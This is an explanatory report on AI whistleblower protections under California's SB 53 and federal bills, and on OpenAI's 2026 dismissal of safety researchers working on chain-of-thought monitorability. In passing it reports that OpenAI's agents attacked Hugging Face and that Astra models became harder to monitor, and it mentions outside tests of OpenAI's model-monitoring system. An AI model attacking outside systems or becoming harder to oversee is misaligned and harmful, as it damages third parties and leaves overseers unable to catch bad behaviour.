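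LawAI identifies two weaknesses in the internal channel that SB 53 requires. The act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also lets employees use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone who honestly misread a test result could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

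### OpenAI's policy set against the act

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) took effect in the same month as SB 53. The policy tells staff they can use the attorney general's hotline to report breaches of the act or potentially catastrophic safety issues. It doesn't mention some of the act's other duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | What OpenAI's policy offers | In the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous internal process for covered employees | The Integrity Line, for all personnel | Yes, and for more people |
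| Monthly updates to the reporter | An update within 30 days for Misconduct; for an AI Safety Concern, a message when the review ends | No |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | Possible notice to the Audit Committee or the SSC in individual cases | No |
| An exception for an accused officer or director | A check for conflicts of interest in Misconduct cases | Only in general terms |
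| Notice of employees' rights, always on display or in writing every year | A reference to the act and a link to the attorney general's whistleblower page | Partly |
| No retaliation for protected reports | A ban on retaliation for any concern raised in good faith | Yes, and for more concerns |
| No policy or contract that prevents protected reports | Freedom to report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI | Yes, though contracts are separate documents |

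AIWI found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates, quarterly reports, annual notice or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, but added that the company may do all of these things anyway. OpenAI must carry out its duties under SB 53, but it does not break the law by leaving them out of the policy. There is no public evidence that it has failed to carry them out.

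The omissions could still mislead staff. An evaluator who has read only the policy might think two months of silence about a safety concern is normal, and not realise that the company might owe them an update.

Someone who has used the Integrity Line knows whether the required monthly updates arrived, and the directors know whether they see the required disclosures every quarter. People outside the company don't have this information. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, but the summary won't show how many people reported only inside their company.

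Because anyone at the company can use the anonymous channel, AIWI suggests that OpenAI treats all employees as covered employees. This may be too generous, since OpenAI could let everyone use the channel and still argue in court that a particular person was not a covered employee.

### What an employee could win

SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a much higher standard than showing that its explanation is probably true.

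The act came too late for Aschenbrenner, but under such a rule he would first have had to show that he was a covered employee, that his security warning met the act's test, and that the directors he wrote to were protected recipients. He would then have had to show that his memo contributed to his dismissal, but not that it was the main reason. If he had, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him over the shared document alone.

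A successful plaintiff can also recover legal fees. A court can issue an order protecting the employee while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

The fines are probably a weaker deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework or makes a false statement the law prohibits, but this penalty doesn't apply to failures in the internal channel.

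### An evaluator, a security engineer and a contractor

Coverage is easiest to establish for a safety evaluator. Suppose an evaluator who tests whether models can help make biological weapons finds that OpenAI skipped a required test. They are almost certainly a covered employee, because their job is to assess this kind of risk. They could report a breach of the framework, a catastrophic risk, or both. SB 53 would not explicitly protect them if they took the finding to a newspaper, even if the danger was imminent.

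A security engineer who finds that an outsider could steal model weights is less certain to count as a "covered employee." LawAI notes that a broad reading of the term would include anyone responsible for information security, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of weights. A narrow reading would include only safety staff, or only those who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide.

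The engineer would also have to connect the weakness to one of the catastrophes the act covers. The definition includes risks from how a company stores a model, so it should be enough for the engineer to have reasonable cause to believe that a thief could use the stolen weights to help build a biological weapon. If the likely thief would instead direct the model to carry out cyberattacks, the danger would not qualify, however large the attacks, because a human would be in charge.

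A breach of the framework would again be simpler to report. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company secures unreleased weights, so a failure to follow those practices would be illegal. The engineer could report it under section 1102.5 without being a covered employee. A weakness that the framework did not address would be harder to report, and a company's own rules are likely to miss such weaknesses.

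Contractors are the least protected, because SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees. AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave dangerously so that the developer can fix it. A contractor doing this for OpenAI might know as much about a model as the evaluator does. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

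OpenAI's policy covers contractors, so they can use the Integrity Line and are promised protection from retaliation. OpenAI asks them to take non-emergency concerns that don't involve its employees to their own employer first. If OpenAI ended the contract after a contractor raised a concern, a contractor without a statutory claim would have little to rely on except that promise. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, OpenAI would still not be allowed to stop contractors from contacting the agency about a securities violation.

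The same contractor could be better off in the European Union. OpenAI says that in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, it extends its protections, where the law requires, to everyone covered by the EU's whistleblowing directive, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and board members. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities took no appropriate action in time or the danger is imminent. But it mainly protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it might not cover a report about a reckless but lawful launch.

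### Late amendments and the case for a narrow rule

The Legislature had considered wider coverage. An early draft of SB 53, reproduced by LegiPlex, let any employee use the internal channel. Legislators later added protection for contractors, then removed it. The Assembly committee listed this removal in September 2025 among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

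*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The criticism of excluding contractors is fair, since they may test the most dangerous capabilities. But "illusion" goes too far, because any employee can still report a breach of the act, and the threshold for a catastrophe is lower than in the early draft, which set it at more than 100 people.

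The best practical argument for a narrow rule is that it could become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented SB 53 as a way to protect the public while still encouraging innovation. Anthropic supported SB 53, but several business groups opposed it or wanted further changes even after the late amendments.

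LawAI offers a better argument for limiting who can report catastrophic risks, which is that safety staff are well placed to judge these risks, so their reports should be better informed. That is a good reason to take their reports more seriously, but it does little to justify leaving others unprotected. An engineer on another team might be the only person to notice that a safeguard is switched off. Limiting the internal channel to safety staff would also make an anonymous reporter easier to identify.

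### The federal bills

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. SB 53 uses almost the same words as the bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard, but it also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. The federal bill does not, so nobody would have to estimate whether more than 50 people could be hurt.

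A similar standard already protects federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it to require a catastrophe before someone may speak up. They also say the bill would protect both internal and external reports, which would close much of the gap that *Digital Realty* left for AI workers.

Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces Urgently Needed AI Whistleblower Bill* explains that, under the bill, current and former employees could complain to the Department of Labor and seek relief in federal court. They could get their jobs back, along with double back pay and compensation for other losses. Employers could not make staff give up these rights in a contract or take disputes to arbitration.

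By June 2026 the bill had not advanced since it was referred to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also protect contractors, including the red-teamer whom California's law leaves out.

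In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version of the defense bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and there is no public sign that either chamber has adopted the whistleblower amendment. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. If Congress passes none of these before its term ends in early January 2027, Grassley will have to introduce his bill again.

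## Telling retaliation from discipline: the dismissals of 2026

A law against retaliation does little for a dismissed employee if nobody can work out why the company dismissed them. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, while ordinary discipline means punishing someone for breaking a rule. An employee can do both in a single e-mail. Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so outsiders usually have to infer the reason from the circumstances.

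OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, is hard to classify as retaliation or discipline. All three worked on safety. OpenAI says they repeatedly mishandled sensitive information, and they say they were doing their jobs.

### What evidence can separate the two

Nobody can retaliate over a concern they have never heard of, so it matters whether the person who decided on the dismissal knew about the concern. But that knowledge alone proves little when the employee is a safety researcher, because safety researchers routinely raise concerns with their managers. A decision-maker who didn't know about the concern may also have relied on someone who did, such as a manager the employee had criticised.

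Timing is most useful for telling retaliation from discipline when the employee seldom raises concerns. Suppose someone raises one concern in two years and is dismissed within the next four weeks. A dismissal at a random point in those two years would have about a 4% chance of falling in that window, so the timing would be suspicious. If the same person had raised a concern every month, any dismissal would have come soon after one of them, so the timing would not help distinguish retaliation from discipline.

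The company's stated reason is more convincing if it identifies a rule, an act and a date that someone could check, and if it stays the same when people challenge it. A company that switches reasons may have decided on the dismissal first and looked for grounds afterwards. Adding detail to the same reason is much less suspicious.

How the company treated other people who did the same thing is often more revealing. Suppose 30 employees regularly talk to outside safety groups, and ten of them have openly criticised a launch. If the company dismisses three of the 30 for careless sharing, and all three are critics, the probability of that happening by chance is about 3%. That would be fairly strong evidence of retaliation, unless the critics had also shared more documents than everyone else. They might well have, because people who worry about a danger have more reason to discuss it with outsiders.

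Finally, a company that wants to know whether an employee broke a rule has good reason to ask them about the accusation, since there may be an innocent explanation. Not asking may suggest that the company had already made up its mind, but it can also result from haste or cautious lawyers, so it is weaker evidence than the treatment of colleagues.

### The researchers and their contacts outside OpenAI

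Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can spot a model's bad behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had been investigating why it had fallen in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to preventing further losses. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July petition for slower development adopted.

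Their work involved a lot of contact with outsiders, some of which OpenAI had approved. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR and Redwood had separately spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models.

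METR published its report on the attack in late August. On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, which raised concerns that the model was harder to monitor. The dismissals came about a month later. The timing is equally consistent with punishment for an embarrassing report and with a search for a leaker.

### What the three say

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." According to his post, which NPR quotes, OpenAI did not tell him what he had said wrong or when, and put nothing in writing.

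In their joint letter, published on 8 October, Korbak and two colleagues write that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies "as they then stood". They add that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its rules while it went on. Their account leaves open the possibility that he broke a rule by mistake while the rules were unclear or changing.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not because, he said, the dismissals were "pretextual".

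Wang's dismissal, by contrast, apparently had little to do with outsiders. She says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's e-mail. The executive had let her into the mailbox to help with recruiting. Once she had no more use for it, she asked IT to cut off her access, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages were mixed in with her own in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

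OpenAI could check most of this in an afternoon. Wang's requests to IT and her message to the executive should still exist, and the mail system may have a record of what she opened. Dismissing her was very harsh if she opened one message and reported it at once, but it would look much more reasonable if she opened twenty over several weeks.

All three also deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though a researcher could also have hoped that publicity would pressure the companies.

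### What OpenAI says

OpenAI has said from the beginning that the three mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. It told reporters this on 1 October, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported, and its later explanations add to that account without contradicting it.

| Date | OpenAI's explanation | What it added |
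|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke trust | The basic charge |
| 7 October | A research leader told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | A denial of retaliation |
| 9 October, on X | A thorough investigation found that they had violated clear policies | An investigation |
| 9 October, to reporters | They violated policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | Repeated violations |
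| 22 October | The messaging app Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | One detail of the alleged conduct |

In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, ABC News reports. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) also carries the statement. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to METR.

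The strongest detail in OpenAI's favour came out two weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the three were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny.

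A company with valuable secrets has good reason to object to this, because it cannot check what employees sent once the messages are gone and may have to assume the worst. Free Press Journal also reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If so, managers would naturally have been less forgiving about unapproved channels and an executive's inbox.

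But people use disappearing messages out of habit or to protect themselves from hackers, as well as to hide leaks, so using them isn't evidence of what someone wrote. Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's directors using a form of disappearing e-mail. Disappearing messages also hurt the researchers, because any who are innocent can't produce the messages that would clear them.

### How well each explanation fits

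OpenAI's managers almost certainly knew that the three cared about safety and worked with outsiders, since the company had hired them to do safety work and had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. It is harder to identify a particular concern for which OpenAI might have punished them. They do not describe a complaint to the Integrity Line or a warning that an executive tried to suppress. Balesni made a broader accusation on X, writing that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

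The letter is more restrained than the posts. The three mostly argue that conduct OpenAI treated as normal in September had become grounds for dismissal, so the remaining employees could not tell what was allowed. This would be unfair but not quite retaliation, because a company worried about leaks can start enforcing a vague rule strictly without caring whether the people it catches are critics.

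OpenAI has given the same reason throughout, but by late October it had still not publicly identified a document, a date or the rule that anyone had broken. It may have ordinary reasons for withholding these details, since publishing them could expose the information it was trying to protect, further damage the researchers' reputations, or cause trouble in a lawsuit.

Those explanations account less well for what OpenAI told the researchers themselves. The researchers already knew what they had shared, so OpenAI could have told Korbak which message to METR had broken which rule without revealing a secret to him. Lawyers might still have advised managers to say as little as possible. But if Korbak's account is accurate, he could not have answered the charge because he did not know what it was.

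OpenAI's private and public explanations also differ slightly. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was his communication with METR, but the company has said publicly that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Both could be true if managers mentioned only part of the case in a short meeting, or if the other violations were mostly Wang's and Balesni's. OpenAI has not made clear whether it means that each person broke the rules more than once or is counting the violations of all three together.

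The biggest gap in the evidence is how OpenAI treated colleagues who acted similarly. Other people at the company must have dealt with METR and Redwood that summer, and some may have used Signal. If OpenAI had let them do so without a warning, its explanation would be much harder to believe. If it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct, the charge of retaliation would look much weaker. Neither side has published examples.

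Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July petition for slower development, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed the rest. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have dismissed the three merely for supporting slower development. It could still have treated Wang differently for coming up with the petition's main idea, but nothing in her account of what OpenAI told her suggests that it did.

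The best evidence would be a dated copy of the information-handling policy as it stood in August. OpenAI says its rules were clear, and the researchers say it was writing them as it went along. If a rule in force at the time required approval for each document that went to METR, and Korbak had seen it, his defence would be much weaker. The research leader's memo of 7 October is a bit awkward for OpenAI, because in it the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The rules on secrets may have been clear even if those on partnerships were not, but the researchers were handling secrets as part of a partnership.

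On the public evidence, outside contacts were probably the real reason OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, since both sides' accounts point that way. The two sides mainly disagree about whether OpenAI had allowed those contacts. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the rules as an excuse to remove critics. Wang's dismissal is harder to understand, and OpenAI's account of it would need the most support.

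### Balesni's talks with directors and the rumoured memo

According to the letter, Balesni was working on the cross-company commitments "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the company's most senior executives). He understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. The letter does not name the directors, so it is unclear whether any of them belonged to the SSC. It is also unclear whether he approached them or they approached him.

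If this is right, Balesni had access to the board that most employees lack, and he still lost his job. Retaliation by executives would also be less likely, because they would have had little reason to punish him for working on monitorability if they wanted companies to coordinate on it. But his own managers or the security team may not have shared their support, and executives may have liked the goal more than the limits it would put on their models.

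The directors' support would not have given him permission to share particular documents. Boards normally make decisions together, and a director who says a project sounds worthwhile has not decided what an employee may send to a competitor or a nonprofit. Still, OpenAI should have asked those directors what he had told them and how they had replied. Their answers could have shown that he had misunderstood his instructions, or that he had followed them.

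The three also mention rumours inside OpenAI about a shared "board-level memo". They write that nobody at the company raised this with them, so they have had no chance to respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. They do not say what the memo was about, whether it was written by or for the directors, or who is supposed to have received it. OpenAI's public statements do not mention a memo.

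Sending a memo to the directors is a way of raising a concern, but sending the directors' own papers to an outsider may be a serious breach. A rumour about a "shared memo" can easily confuse the two. If OpenAI relied on the memo when it dismissed the researchers, it should have asked them about it first. If it did not, managers could have told staff so and spared three former colleagues a damaging story.

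### The letter of 8 October

The three addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They describe these bodies as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI, but do not explain who sits on the Mission Advisory Council or what it can decide. OpenAI's January policy does not name the council among the places where Compliance may send a safety concern.

They asked OpenAI to do three things:

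- keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR;
- avoid developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring them;
- let safety researchers keep talking openly with colleagues and outside organisations, under clear rules.

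They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals. That makes the letter more useful to the SSC in one way, because its members could act on the requests without deciding who was right. But the committee would still have had good reason to look into the dismissals. If safety staff become afraid to report problems, the directors will learn less about the models whose release they must approve.

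The committee could have asked for the investigators' report, the policies in force at the time and a list of comparable cases, then had an outside lawyer read them. That would have taken a few days and could have been done without making any secret public. A dismissal is not obviously a safety or security decision, so the SSC may not have had the power to reverse one. Any member who had talked to Balesni about his work would have been a witness and should have left the review to the others.

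It is not clear whether the SSC or either of the other bodies replied. OpenAI's management had evidently seen the recommendations before the letter became public, since the research leader's memo endorsed them a day earlier. By 23 October, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give more details in the coming weeks. Those contracts could settle what the assessors may see, but employees would also need to know what they may tell an assessor without asking permission first.

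According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and that he would send it a demand for transparency. Nolan also mentions a subpoena from California's attorney general and a Federal Trade Commission investigation, but these concern OpenAI's security incidents and safety practices, not the dismissals.

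The three may not legally count as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and he withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right. So even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for being too open with METR, it may have acted badly without breaking the law. Balesni's discussions with directors were internal, so a court might treat them differently.

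### The executive who opposed a launch

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and objecting to the launch of "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern at OpenAI.

OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised and attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. OpenAI was more specific here than when it dismissed the three researchers, at least in naming a type of misconduct and a victim. The alleged misconduct also has no obvious connection with her objection to the launch, whereas sharing information was a large part of the researchers' work.

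The timing looks worse for OpenAI here because the dismissal came soon after an objection to a particular launch, which is easier to single out than a safety researcher's everyday worries. But senior executives argue about launches fairly often, and weeks are long enough for an unrelated complaint to arrive and HR to investigate it.

The most useful fact would be when the male employee first complained. If he complained before she opposed the launch, retaliation would be much less likely, although managers could still have taken an old complaint more seriously once she became inconvenient. If he complained afterwards, it would matter a lot whether he did so on his own or at a manager's suggestion. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives for similar behaviour.

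OpenAI can't easily publish any of this to prove it acted fairly, because the man who complained is entitled to some privacy. Requiring OpenAI to identify a complainant in order to defend itself would also discourage people from reporting discrimination. An independent investigator could read the complaint in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Sayidali and colleagues are right that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation, but that difficulty isn't evidence that it happened.

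| Evidence | Korbak | Balesni | Wang | January executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did managers know about the person's concerns? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Probably, since she had objected to the launch |
| Is the timing suspicious? | Not very | Not very | Not very | Somewhat |
| What reason did OpenAI give? | Communication with METR, according to him | Too much talk with outside safety groups, according to him | Access to an executive's e-mail, according to her | Sexual discrimination |
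| Have colleagues who did the same kept their jobs? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Could the person answer the charge? | Not in detail, according to him | Not in detail, according to him | Unclear, though she says she reported the access herself | Unknown |

### Information handling in 2024 and 2026

The researchers' dismissals resemble Aschenbrenner's in 2024 more than they resemble the executive's. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal for The Information, could not say what he had allegedly leaked either. Like Balesni, he defended his sharing as careful and normal. But OpenAI eventually showed him the line it objected to, and he had already received a formal warning, while the 2026 researchers do not mention one.

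A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could easily accuse them of mishandling information. Safety researchers can rarely explain a danger without mentioning a test result, a model's design or an internal decision, and most of that is confidential. If a researcher discusses such things with outsiders twice a week, a strict investigator reading a year's messages will have about a hundred conversations to choose from, and even a careful person will probably have said too much in one of them.

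The same argument supports OpenAI. People who have that many sensitive conversations have more chances to do serious damage, and the company can't exempt them from its rules just because they mean well. OpenAI could make the charge more credible by agreeing in advance who may talk to which organisation, about what, and through which app. Employees could then check what was allowed before sending a message, and investigators could compare the message with the agreement.

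### Whether others have become afraid to speak

The three researchers say that the dismissals have had a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet because they have seen, or think they have seen, what happened to someone who spoke. They write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part" of the job. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

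The dismissed employees are well placed to hear from friends at OpenAI, but they also have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. No current employee has publicly confirmed their account, though frightened employees would be unlikely to. Forlini found signs that staff were still arguing about the dismissals, which suggests that they had not stopped talking to one another. It is much less clear that they would still e-mail the same opinions to a director.

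Employees could become more cautious even if the dismissals were entirely justified. Engineers who read that a colleague lost his job for sending a particular file to METR learn not to send such files, but if they hear only about a "breach of trust", they have to guess what he did, and may stop talking to METR, avoid Signal and say less in meetings. OpenAI's silence about the details may have protected its secrets and the researchers' privacy, but it probably spread fear further than the offence warranted.

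The reported phone checks could have a similar effect. An employee might use a personal phone to contact a regulator, a lawyer or a director because the company can't read what's on it. There is no sign that OpenAI was looking for such messages, and it may have had good reason to look for leaked designs. But employees who think security staff might ask to see their phones will be less willing to put a concern in writing. OpenAI could reassure them by promising that its investigators will not read messages to regulators, lawyers or directors, and by having an outside lawyer separate those messages from the rest.
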